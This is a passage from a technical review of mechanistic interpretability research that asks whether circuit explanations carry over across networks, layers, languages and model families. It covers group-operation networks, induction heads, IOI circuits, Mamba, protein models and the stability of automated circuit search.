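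Suppose b moves object 1 to position 3. The combined rearrangement then moves object 1 to position 5 only if a moves whatever is in position 3 to position 5. A neuron can check this as follows:

1. It assigns the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.
2. From b, it receives the value of the position to which b moves object 1.
3. From a, it receives minus the value of the position whose contents a moves to position 5.
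4. If these are the same position, the two values cancel. Otherwise their sum is positive or negative.

A positive sum makes the neuron fire, which shows that the answer does not move object 1 to position 5. The neuron does not fire on negative sums, so another neuron with the signs reversed has to detect them. Together, 25 such checks, one for each pairing of an object with a position, identify the answer. The rearrangements that move a given object to a given position form a coset, and the networks also used other kinds of coset.

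Almost every neuron's input was constant on each of a set of cosets, which the matrix account does not predict. In 126 of the 128 networks, removing the neurons that failed a loose test for this pattern had no effect on accuracy.

Stander and colleagues also explained why the matrix account fit so well. Their network effectively counts how many cosets the right answer and a candidate c share, which is closely related to the trace. In the most common representation, the trace equals the number of objects that the right answer and c move to the same position, minus one. The right answer scores 5 by counting and 4 by the trace, while the best wrong answer scores 3 by counting and 2 by the trace. Because the two formulas differ only by a constant, the output scores can't be used to tell which one the network uses.

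Stander and colleagues tested the coset account causally by altering the networks. Reversing the sign of what neurons receive from one input reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing it for both inputs left accuracy at 100%. The coset account predicts these results, but so does the matrix account, because reversing the sign of one matrix reverses the sign of the product, while reversing both leaves the product unchanged.

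A more distinctive test replaced each neuron's activation function with the absolute value, so that it responded to negative sums as well as positive ones. The networks remained 100% accurate, and their already tiny error fell by a factor of about five million. The coset account explains this improvement, while the matrix account gives no reason to expect it.

### Verification by compact proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) re-examined the same kind of network in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* and concluded that both earlier accounts were incomplete. Each neuron belongs to a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and takes constant values on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found, but both properties follow from a more specific structure. In the most common representation, the network uses five evenly spaced vectors in four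 dimensions, one for each object, and the matrix for each rearrangement of the objects rearranges the vectors in the same way.

Unlike the coset account, this structure requires all 25 checks to use the same list of position values. If one neuron assigned 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the positions and another used unrelated numbers, each check could still work, but a wrong answer could get the highest combined score for some inputs. With a shared list, the scores depend only on how a candidate differs from the right answer, so the circuit works equally well for every pair of inputs.

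It also explains why one of the two four-dimensional representations is common and the other rare. The common one needs five vectors, and therefore 5² = 25 neurons, while the rare one needs at least ten vectors and 100 neurons. The smaller the minimum number of vectors a representation needs, the more often networks learned it across the 50 earlier seeds. This is a good use of comparison across networks because the explanation accounts for the pattern of differences between them as well as what they share.

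Wu and colleagues then turned each explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network. The program works in four steps:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. For each pair of inputs, it calculates the minimum lead of the right answer over the wrong ones in the idealised version.
3. It calculates the most by which the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
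4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must be right on all of these.

The result is a valid minimum even if the explanation is wrong, because a poor idealised version only makes the possible reduction larger. Anyone can find a small network's exact accuracy by trying every pair, so the proof also has to be faster than that. Wu and colleagues call such a proof compact. They tried three programs on 100 networks trained from different seeds:

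| Method | Average accuracy proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Proof from the vector account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Proof from the coset account | 0% | Not reported |

The program proved close to 100% for about half of the networks and nothing for the rest, so the 50.4% is not typical of any one network. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 did not fit their explanation. Some of these used different position values in different neurons, and others lacked some of the 25 checks. Yet all 100 networks satisfied both earlier descriptions and were essentially perfect at the task. Networks that differ only in their seed can therefore share the properties described in two published explanations and still differ in how their neurons work together.

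A proof of high accuracy is strong evidence that an explanation captures what matters, but a failed proof is only weak evidence against it. Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn the informal coset account into a program, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They challenged the earlier causal tests more directly by repeating them on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction.

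### Why replication did not settle the dispute

The matrix account had passed its tests in networks of two architectures, trained on seven groups from several seeds, which is a thorough replication by the usual standards of interpretability research. But the tests mostly measured things that the rival account also predicts, such as output scores that follow the trace. A match was therefore almost as likely if the matrix account was wrong as if it was right, and repeating the tests on more networks could not distinguish the two accounts.

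Stander and colleagues made progress by looking for a property that the first account did not predict, and Wu and colleagues did so by requiring the explanation to specify how the neurons work together. Neither step required a second network. Additional networks were most useful when they differed from one another. They learned some representations more often than others, which gave the new account a pattern to explain, and the networks without a proof showed where that account stopped working.

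Researchers have not settled on a single account. McCracken and colleagues treat the coset result as refuting the matrix account, although Wu and colleagues had found that both accounts describe real properties of the same neurons. McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that networks trained on any group will learn exact or approximate cosets. They base this on modular addition and rearrangements, which they regard as the least and most structured cases, and they acknowledge that they have not tested the groups in between.

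## Do language models share circuits?

Researchers who compare circuits in language models mostly work with a few models that others have released. They don't have exact formulas for the rival explanations or hundreds of cheap training runs. Some use the explanation of one model to predict what they will find in the next, then check the prediction. Others search the next model for a circuit from scratch and note how similar it looks. An explanation passes this second test more easily, because researchers can choose which properties to compare after they have found the circuit.

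### Induction heads in models of different sizes

Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads appear after roughly 2–5 billion tokens of training in models of very different sizes. They also tested the prediction that one-layer models would not develop the circuit, which needs two layers, and found that it was correct. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the key from the previous position, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models showed the sudden improvement in using earlier text that normally accompanies induction heads. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because there would be little reason to expect that result without the explanation.

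Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for induction heads in newer models. The test sequences contained 256 random tokens, with one pair A B near the start or middle and a second A at the end, so that the model should predict B. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended from the second A to B at least 50 times as much as to an average other position. This threshold came from Pythia-410M, and Xu applied it unchanged to three models with about a billion active parameters:

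| Model | Induction heads | Accuracy before | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

This is a real test because Xu set the criterion in advance and the heads could have turned out not to matter. But the models could barely do the task to begin with, and the results of the random controls vary widely. In a related test on Pythia-1B, removing one random set of heads raised accuracy to 36%, while removing each of eight other random sets gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28%.

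The explanation also implies that removing the previous-token heads should stop induction. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.3% in all three models. However, the control figures for this test are identical to those in the table, so they appear to come from removing three or four heads in the induction heads' layers. A proper control would remove eight or nine heads from the previous-token heads' layers.

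Xu also trained a 51-million-parameter model from six seeds on simple stories, some of which include a secret code that the model must recall later. In one seed, four heads in the first layer did most of the retrieval. Removing them reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four others from that layer had no effect. In the other five seeds, Xu's method identified heads in the last three of the eight layers.

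The heads may differ between seeds in how they work as well as where they are. Xu likens the four first-layer heads to induction heads, but they have no earlier head to read from, so they can't be running the two-step induction circuit. The codes all come from a list of 512 words, so these heads may attend to any word on the list.

### The IOI circuit during training

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied whether a circuit survives as training continues. Pythia's developers saved 154 copies of each model while training it on 300 billion tokens. For Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the researchers used an automated method to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of each copy's performance on IOI and three other tasks.

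The attention heads' roles changed a good deal during training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday" lost this function while another head became better at it. The model's performance stayed stable throughout.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit in the final copy of Pythia-160M and turned it into three measurements:

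1. How much of the attention heads' direct effect on the choice of name comes from name movers and copy suppression heads, which lower the score of words that have already appeared?
2. How much of the effect on the name movers comes from S-Inhibition Heads?
3. How much of the effect on the S-Inhibition Heads comes from induction and duplicate-token heads?

They took these measurements in other copies of the same model and in larger models, selecting the heads each time by their function. Once the circuit had formed, the shares were generally above 50%, and the first was above 70%. None shifted sharply when individual heads changed roles.

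This is one of the better tests of an explanation on language models. The researchers chose the measurements in advance and included the connections between the heads as well as the heads themselves. The measurements also allow for the heads to move, as they should if only the algorithm is stable.

The third measurement is the weakest, since a head could qualify with just an above-average score for induction or for attending to duplicates. The study has no baseline for how large a share this criterion would capture by chance. The models also all have the same architecture and training data, and the main comparison uses one seed per size, although Baherwani and colleagues found large differences in timing between seeds.

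The larger models did not use identical circuits either. Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while the others did. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components; for IOI, the correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.72.

### GPT-2 and Pythia

GPT-2 small and medium share an IOI circuit, which Sun and Toneva compared with the one in Pythia models. The two circuits have a lot in common, including S-Inhibition Heads that direct the name movers.

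The clearest difference is in the copy suppression heads. In GPT-2 small they work against the right answer by lowering the score of the name the model is about to output, but in Pythia they help. Tigges and colleagues explain that both names already have high scores when these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the one that has appeared more often. The heads work the same way in both families but have opposite effects on the task. Predicting their effect in Pythia from their effect in GPT-2 would therefore give the wrong result, even with a correct account of what each head computes.

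### IOI in OLMo and OLMoE

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tried to extend the GPT-2 explanation to Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMo 1B is an ordinary transformer, while OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. In each model, Xu selected heads whose attention patterns matched those of four classes of heads in the GPT-2 circuit, then ablated each group. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, over 500 sentences.

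| Heads removed | Pythia-1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-Inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different group mattered most in each model. Xu concludes that the method works across models, but the circuit it finds in one does not carry over to the others. Several of the predictions made before the test failed. For three reasons, though, these failures don't refute the GPT-2 explanation.

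First, GPT-2 small would nearly fail the name mover test, because its backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. The same may have happened in Pythia-1B. Removing its name movers and S-Inhibition Heads together reduced accuracy by 53 points, and the model then tended to rank the wrong name above the right one. Removing either group alone had a much smaller effect, as one would expect if other heads can compensate. Such compensation would also help reconcile the Pythia-1B result with the Pythia study by Tigges and colleagues, who held the other heads' activity fixed while measuring each head's direct effect, so backups could not hide it.

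Second, accuracy depends both on whether the model outputs a name at all and on whether it chooses the right one. All three models scored the right name above the wrong one in more than 99% of sentences. OLMoE's accuracy is lower because it often ranks some other word first. Removing its S-Inhibition Heads left accuracy almost unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so these heads do affect the choice between the names.

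Third, Xu chose the heads by where they attend. A head can attend to the repeated name without reducing the name movers' attention to it, and only heads that reduce that attention are S-Inhibition Heads in the original sense.

The most interesting result is that Pythia lost 82 points when Xu removed its previous-token heads. The loss doesn't seem to reflect general damage, since removing the same heads had no effect on another task, completing a range of years. The GPT-2 circuit also includes previous-token heads, which send their output to induction heads that help mark the repeated name. But removing Pythia's induction heads lowered its score by only one point. Either Pythia uses its previous-token heads differently, or other heads take over when the induction heads are removed. Tracing where the previous-token heads send their output would help decide between these explanations.

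Xu also reports that a model with GPT-2 small's architecture can't do the task, preferring the right name only 57% of the time. This model appears to be a copy that someone else trained on different text. The original GPT-2 small almost always prefers the right name, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured its accuracy at 79.7%. If the model is a retrained copy, two networks with the same architecture can differ in whether they learn a task, so researchers have to check that both learned it before comparing their circuits.

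### Other tasks and model families

Across IOI and three other tasks, Xu reports that no two combinations of task and model share the same most important group of heads with a similar effect. This claim is easy to satisfy because effects are rarely equal. OLMo and OLMoE come close to being an exception on a task that gives the home cities of two people and asks where one of them lives. Removing previous-token heads did the most damage in both models, by 32 points in OLMo and 38 in OLMoE.

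The range-of-years task gives clearer evidence of a difference. The model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In each model, Xu removed the five heads that attended most strongly to the starting year's last two digits. Accuracy fell by 69 points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and 1 in OLMo, while removing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. OLMo's preference for later years weakened, so the heads contribute to that preference, but OLMo doesn't depend on them as Pythia does.

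Results for number comparison also vary by model family. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, used causal interventions on models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The Qwen models shared a consistent structure, in which a small set of attention heads writes the signal needed for the answer. In other families, the relevant information appeared much earlier and was spread over more components. The study presents this as a comparison of structures across models, rather than a test of predictions from an explanation of one model. Its results show that models can perform well on the same task without sharing a circuit. But differences in where a signal appears and how widely it is spread don't by themselves show that the models compare numbers by different steps.

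In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) counted how many heads had to be ablated to cause 80% of the possible damage. For IOI, the count was two to five across three Pythia models and one in each of three Qwen2.5 models. Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Qwen uses this design, but Pythia does not. Ablating one shared set can disable six or seven heads at once, so the counts aren't directly comparable.

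In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head was in the first layer, and disabling attention in that layer also destroyed factual recall. The head may do general input processing that many tasks need. Venkatesh's control, a random head from a middle layer, can't rule this out. On another task, Xu found that removing five random first-layer heads from OLMo lowered its score by 58 points on average. Qwen and Pythia also differ in their training data, as Venkatesh acknowledges. Venkatesh counted heads but didn't test what they compute, so the study is not a replication of the IOI explanation.

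Some searches have found similarities across model families. *A Implies B* (2024) identified four types of attention head that Mistral-7B uses for a logical reasoning problem, including heads that find the relevant rule and heads that process the facts. It then used activation patching to find the most influential heads in Gemma-2-9B, whose attention patterns fell into the same four types. The paper calls this evidence preliminary. Knowing the four types in advance makes it easier to sort new heads into them, and the comparison covers only where the heads attend.

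*Successor Heads* (2023) found attention heads that map an item to the next in its sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday", in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The paper defines these heads by their effect on the output, which can be checked from the weights. Xu instead searched for heads that attend to the latest item in a sequence. In Pythia-1B, the top candidate gave 91% of its attention to the token before that item and 7% to the item itself. A search based on attention patterns may therefore miss a head that another model uses for the same function.

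### Induction in Mamba

Mamba is a harder test because it has no attention heads. In each layer, a small filter mixes each token with the three preceding ones before the result enters the layer's running memory. Wang, Ge and colleagues, who compared the features of Mamba and Pythia-160M, also looked for Mamba's induction circuit. They used sequences of random tokens in which A B occurs once and A occurs again 8 to 128 tokens later. They replaced one activation at a time with its value from a sequence with a different A or B, and measured how far the score for B fell.

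1. Replacing the memory just before the second A had by far the largest effect in layer 17 of 24, where B's score fell by 8 to 10. Layer 20 had a smaller effect at every distance.
2. Within layer 17, the information entered the memory at the token after B. Replacing the input there reduced the score by 9 to 17, while replacing it at A or B had almost no effect.
3. That input combines A and B through the filter. Replacing B's contribution reduced the score by 9 to 15, and replacing A's reduced it by 8 to 11.

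The effect of replacing the first A is the best evidence that this is induction. B is still in the sequence, but the second A no longer leads the model to it, because B is now stored with a different token. A circuit that only stored recent tokens would not depend on A in this way.

The main steps therefore match those in a transformer, but the details differ. A transformer combines A and B at B's position, while Mamba combines them one position later. Wang, Ge and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif. Mamba could store the pair without the delay, and the researchers don't know why it doesn't. They also briefly examined IOI and saw the same delay, with information about each name entering the memory at the next token.

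They searched for the circuit in Mamba from scratch and describe the comparison as qualitative. Still, the result fits the earlier experiment by Olsson and colleagues. Mamba's filter mixes neighbouring tokens much as the altered keys did in that experiment, so one layer can both form the pair and store it without a separate previous-token head. Someone could have predicted this before looking inside Mamba, but nobody seems to have. Both models learned from the same collection of text, so their training data is not independent.

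### Repeated segments in proteins

Protein models remove that limitation. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied ESM-3 and ESM-C, transformers trained to fill in missing amino acids, the units that make up a protein. Many proteins contain a segment twice, sometimes with mutations in one copy. The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy and tested whether the model could recover it from the other. Both models were at least 99% accurate when the copies were identical and about 79% accurate when they differed.

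The researchers used an automated method to find circuits that retained at least 85% of the model's performance. In ESM-3, the circuit for identical copies used about 14% of the components, and the circuit for mutated copies used about 17%. The circuit for mutated copies also worked on identical ones, but the circuit for identical copies did not fully work on mutated ones.

They then grouped the 149 attention heads that the search selected most consistently in ESM-3. Most attended to positions a fixed distance ahead or behind, and 43 favoured particular amino acids. A small group behaved like induction heads, attending from the hidden position to the matching position in the other copy, and these were the first to raise the score of the right amino acid. The circuit also had parts with no obvious counterpart in a language model, including neurons that respond to groups of amino acids that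 often replace each other in evolution.

The resemblance to language models is good evidence that induction-like heads don't depend on something peculiar to written text. However, the matching step must differ. The current amino acid is hidden, so the model can't search for another copy of it. It has to line up the two segments using the surrounding amino acids, and it can use those on both sides. The head then copies from the matching position, not from the one after it as in a language model. "Find the corresponding place and copy what is there" describes both cases, but it is a much less specific explanation than the original two-head circuit.

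Pomerants and colleagues also measured how strongly groups of components affect one another. The fixed-distance heads influenced the induction heads with a score of 1.56, as the language-model account would suggest. The blocks of neurons had a slightly larger influence, at 2.02. These scores are approximations, and the researchers did not test whether removing the fixed-distance heads stops the induction heads from finding the right place. They grouped the heads partly by a measure of induction, so they were partly looking for this resemblance, but they did not specify in advance how the whole circuit should be connected.

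The two protein models had similar mechanisms. The main difference was that only ESM-3 used neurons that respond to amino acids known to disrupt a common spiral structure in proteins. Pomerants and colleagues suggest this is because ESM-3 also trained on protein structures, while ESM-C trained on sequences alone. Training a second ESM-C with structural data and checking whether these neurons appear would test that explanation directly.

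## Can an explanation be checked elsewhere in the same network?

A second network may list its components in a different order, use different coordinates and have learned from different data. Researchers avoid these problems if they can find another copy of a circuit in the network they have already studied. They can compare the two copies directly, without a fitted map that might account for some of the match. Both copies come from the same training run, so a difference in seed or training data can't explain a mismatch.

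However, the copies are not independent. If a quirk of the training data or the tools misled researchers about the first copy, it will probably mislead them about the second.

### Rotated curve detectors

The clearest copies are neurons related by a symmetry, such as InceptionV1's curve detectors, which are tuned to different orientations. According to Olah and colleagues, each one detects its curve piece by piece, using simpler curve detectors from an earlier layer. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each early detector to each later one, with one weight for each relative position. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace the curve.

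If this explanation is right, rotating the curve should rotate the grid. For a quarter turn anticlockwise, the prediction is

w(θ + 90°, φ + 90°, −y, x) ≈ w(θ, φ, x, y)

where w is the weight from an early detector with orientation φ, located x steps to the right of the centre and y steps above it, to a later detector with orientation θ. Suppose a detector has a weight of 0.3 two steps to the right of the centre. The detector a quarter turn away should have a weight of about 0.3 two steps above the centre, from an early detector that is also a quarter turn away. For smaller angles the rotated grid doesn't line up with the original positions, so the prediction is less exact.

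Olah and colleagues found that the weights do rotate with the orientation of the curve, and called this an equivariant circuit. They also noticed that when the early and later detectors differ slightly in orientation, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that the early detector fits better. This also follows from the explanation, because a curve's direction changes along its length.

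Comparing rotated detectors is better for refuting an explanation than for confirming it. Curves occur at many orientations in photographs, so the network probably detects them all in the same way. A detector whose weights didn't rotate would therefore be a serious problem for the explanation. But many wrong explanations also predict the rotation. If the neurons responded only to the rims of round objects, for example, their weights would show the same symmetry.

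The comparison could also help with the many smaller weights that Olah and colleagues did not understand. A small weight that reappears in every detector of the family, rotated to match, probably has a function. One that appears in only a single detector is more likely to be an accident of training or to reflect something specific to that orientation.

InceptionV1 also has mirrored pathways for dog heads facing left and right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step over three layers, and later neurons combine them to respond to heads facing either way. Neurons that detect a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side. An explanation of the left-facing pathway therefore predicts the weights of the right-facing one, with left and right swapped. It also predicts that activating one pathway suppresses the other, which researchers couldn't test if the pathways were in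 separate networks.

This match is more informative than finding another rotated curve detector would be, because the network could have recognised dogs from eyes, fur and snouts in any arrangement, without mirrored pathways. But some parts of the head also influence the later detectors without going through either pathway, so the two pathways are not the whole circuit.

### Moving a neuron's output to another layer

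Language models have no obvious equivalent of rotating an image, but researchers can compare their layers. *The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) points out that the residual stream gives every weight matrix a shared coordinate system. A neuron's contribution to the stream is its activation multiplied by a fixed vector, so researchers can compare a neuron in layer 10 with one in layer 20 by comparing their vectors, as long as a given vector has the same effect at both layers.

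The J-lens is one way to measure this effect. As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, researchers slightly change the residual stream at layer ℓ, record how the final layer changes, and average the results over many texts to get a matrix J_ℓ. If U is the matrix that converts the final layer into token scores, a neuron that adds the vector v at layer ℓ changes those scores by approximately U J_ℓ v. Its output has the same meaning at layer m if U J_m v raises the scores of the same tokens.

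Earlier studies had suggested that representations change from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them. One neuron, in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. It may therefore be better to search for a counterpart in another layer by looking for neurons that promote the same tokens than by looking for neurons that fire on the same text.

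Part of this consistency follows from the architecture. A vector added at layer 10 stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, so moving it to layer 11 changes only which layers can respond to it. Agreement between distant layers is more informative. The result also covers only what neurons write to the stream. Two neurons could both add "John" but fire for different reasons, so a circuit explanation would also have to predict their inputs.

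### SAE features in neighbouring layers

The residual stream creates a similar problem for researchers who match SAE features from layer to layer. If layer 6 adds an orthogonal vector half as long as the one it receives, the stream before and after that layer still has a cosine similarity of 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. An SAE trained on the stream after layer 6 may therefore find a feature because it was already there after layer 5. In that case, a match between the two layers' SAEs is no evidence that the network computes the feature twice.

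Researchers can still use such matches to find the layer where a feature first appears, and then examine that layer for the circuit that computes it. To find a second copy of the computation, they would need to study what each layer adds, for example with transcoders.

Even with shared coordinates, two SAEs can also disagree about features that the network has in both layers, because what each SAE learns depends on its own seed.

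### Verb agreement in 29 languages

Researchers can also change the input and check whether the model still uses the same components. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) does this with verbs that change to match their subject. Spanish has "hablo", "hablas" and "habla" where English has "speak", "speak" and "speaks", and Swedish uses "talar" for every subject. The paper tests six models from five families on 24 languages that conjugate verbs, four that don't in the cases tested, and English.

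The prompts followed the pattern "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", translated into each language. For each prompt, the researchers changed the pronoun to make a corrupted version. They then patched one attention head at a time into the corrupted run and calculated

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_original − Δ_corrupted)

where Δ is the score of the original verb form minus the score of the other form. For example, if Δ is 4 in the original run, −2 in the corrupted run and −0.5 after patching, the head recovers 1.5/6, or 25%, of the difference.

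This gave each language a profile with one number per head. Gidi and colleagues ignored the signs and correlated the profiles of different languages within the same model. Correlations between conjugating languages averaged 0.59 but varied a good deal (standard deviation 0.32). In saved copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, the similarity tended to increase during training.

Some heads may have large effects on almost any task, which would produce a positive correlation even without a shared circuit for agreement. The best control is the comparison with languages that don't conjugate verbs. For this comparison, Gidi and colleagues used a simpler measure, the increase in the correct verb form's score. Conjugating languages were much more similar to each other than to non-conjugating ones. In all six models, English was also closer to the conjugating languages when the contrast involved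 "speaks" than when both subjects take "speak".

This supports the idea that the shared heads handle agreement. But when the verb form stays the same, changing the pronoun may have little effect on the verb's score, so patching has little to restore. The resulting profile could be mostly noise, which would make it correlate weakly with any other profile. Researchers could check for noise by comparing profiles from two halves of the same language's prompts.

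Gidi and colleagues also looked at heads that ranked among the 20 most important in both languages of a pair. They divided each head's attention between the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else, and found an average similarity of about 0.93 across conjugating languages. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average profiles for conjugating and non-conjugating languages, which they describe as a stark contrast, have a cosine similarity of 0.98. They also compared each head with itself on prompts with nearly the same structure, so some similarity is expected.

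If Spanish and Finnish use the same heads, Finnish provides new inputs for the same circuit, not a second copy of it. Those inputs can show whether the explanation applies beyond the language in which researchers developed it. A stronger test would fix the circuit first and then vary the sentences more widely. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) does this by finding agreement circuits in Pythia models using sentences with a prepositional phrase between the subject and the verb, then evaluating those circuits on sentences with a relative clause or nothing in that position.

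### One head, different signals

A head can be important for two prompts but receive different information in each. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed a method that traces this information for a single prompt:

1. Choose a head and two tokens, one of which attends strongly to the other.
2. Split the head's matrix W_Q W_Kᵀ into a sum of simpler parts, σ_k u_k v_kᵀ. Each part is a channel that compares one direction at the attending token with one direction at the attended token.
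3. Calculate how much each earlier component contributes to the attention through each channel.
4. Remove the largest contributions until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused it.
5. Repeat the process for the heads that sent those signals.

They applied this to IOI prompts with 15 different wordings and both orders of the names. They defined the distance between two circuits as the share of their combined signals that appear in only one of them. If each circuit has 150 signals and they share 100, there are 200 different signals, 100 of which appear in only one circuit, so the distance is 0.5.

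In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they formed many smaller groups by wording. An explanation based on an average over all the prompts could miss this variation in either model.

In GPT-2 small, the signals received by one of the Name Mover Heads when the right name came first had a negative cosine similarity with those it received when the right name came second. When the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Another head writes the same property at the end of the sentence, so the name mover attends to "Kelly". When the right name comes first, the signals seem to depend on more general cues about parallel structure. Franco and colleagues conclude that the model uses different mechanisms in the two cases.

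A single mechanism could also produce opposite signals. Suppose the S-Inhibition Heads send +1 to keep attention off the first name and −1 to keep it off the second. Reversing the order of the names would then reverse the signal without changing the algorithm. The original IOI explanation already includes information about the repeated name's position. Researchers could test this by reversing the signal from one kind of prompt and inserting it into the other. If the same mechanism handles both, the name mover should still choose the right name.

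The descriptions of the signals can't settle the question, and Franco and colleagues call them only suggestive. A language model wrote them, and only 63% of those for GPT-2 small passed a test of whether they fit the signal's strongest examples better than they fit random text.

They also compared IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in a multilingual model, mGPT. The model reused components across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and distance on the language family tree was 0.88, but it is based on only six pairs of languages.

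Gidi and colleagues always patched between prompts in the same language, so the heads they found could likewise carry different signals in different languages. A direct test would be to copy a head's output from a Spanish prompt into a Finnish one. If the two languages share the signal, the Finnish verb should shift towards the form that matches the Spanish pronoun. Researchers wouldn't need to fit a map, because both prompts run through the same model.

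### Backup heads

The search for a second copy can also turn up a component that does the same job only when the first one fails, like the Backup Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small. The invented numbers below show how such a backup could contribute to the score of the right name:

| Heads ablated | Name mover's contribution | Backup's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Name mover | 0 | 1.8 |
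| Backup | 2.0 | 0 |

The backup head looks like an excellent counterpart to the name mover only when the name mover has been removed. In the intact network, the backup contributes one-twentieth as much. Researchers therefore need to measure both heads in the intact network and after ablation before treating them as copies.

The backup may follow a different rule, such as copying the name only if no earlier head has done so. Its circuit would then include an input from the name mover that the name mover's own circuit lacks. Alternatively, the backup's output may barely change. Most transformers rescale the residual stream before they score the next token, so removing one large contribution can increase the effect of the others. Measuring the backup's output before the rescaling would help distinguish these possibilities.

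A backup can still help test the explanation of the components it depends on. Researchers could ablate the name movers, remove the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads, and see whether the backups start to copy the repeated name. If they do, that supports the claim that the signal directs attention away from that name. But the name movers and their backups receive the signal from the same heads, so a mistake about how those heads produce it would affect tests on either.

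## How can a real difference be told from an artefact of the method?

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by hand. Researchers now often use an algorithm to search each network for a circuit, so they are comparing the outputs of two searches. If the search is unstable, it can return different circuits even when the networks work in the same way. The circuits can also look similar when the networks do the task differently, because the search mostly picks up parts needed for every task.

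### How the search chooses edges

Many of these algorithms choose edges, the connections through which one component reads another's output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. Activation patching can measure each edge's effect directly, but doing this for every edge on every prompt is slow, so researchers often estimate all the effects at once with edge attribution patching (EAP):

score = (activation on corrupted prompt − activation on clean prompt) × gradient

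The gradient is how fast the output changes as the activation starts to change. If an activation would go from 2 to 5 and the gradient is 0.1, the estimated effect is 0.3. This estimate is wrong if the gradient changes along the way, so a popular variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Researchers then average each edge's score over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges.

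*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured where noise enters this process. In GPT-2 small, even the exact effect of an edge varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. For the EAP estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Because the cut-off either keeps an edge or drops it, a small difference in score can change the circuit. Suppose two edges have true average scores of 1.00 and 1.05, with standard deviations as large as their means, and the circuit has room for only one. With 100 prompts, the search would pick the wrong edge about 36% of the time.

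Overlap between two circuits is usually measured with the Jaccard index, the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The circuits had an average overlap of 0.56 when the original prompts were resampled at random, with repeats allowed, and 0.79 when new prompts were generated. A resampled set leaves out about 37% of the original prompts, so each search probably had less information, which may explain the lower overlap.

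Changing the settings could have a larger effect. When the instruction-tuned Llama model completed a range of years, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges. These circuits shared only 3 edges, an overlap of 0.09, yet both gave the same answer as the full model on about 80% of prompts. The overlap for IOI was as low as 0.07, but this is less informative because those circuits had only 6 and 9 edges and disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts.

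Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings. If the circuits found by two searches of the same network overlap by only 0.56, an overlap of 0.5 between circuits from two networks is very little evidence that the networks differ.

### Voting over a thousand searches

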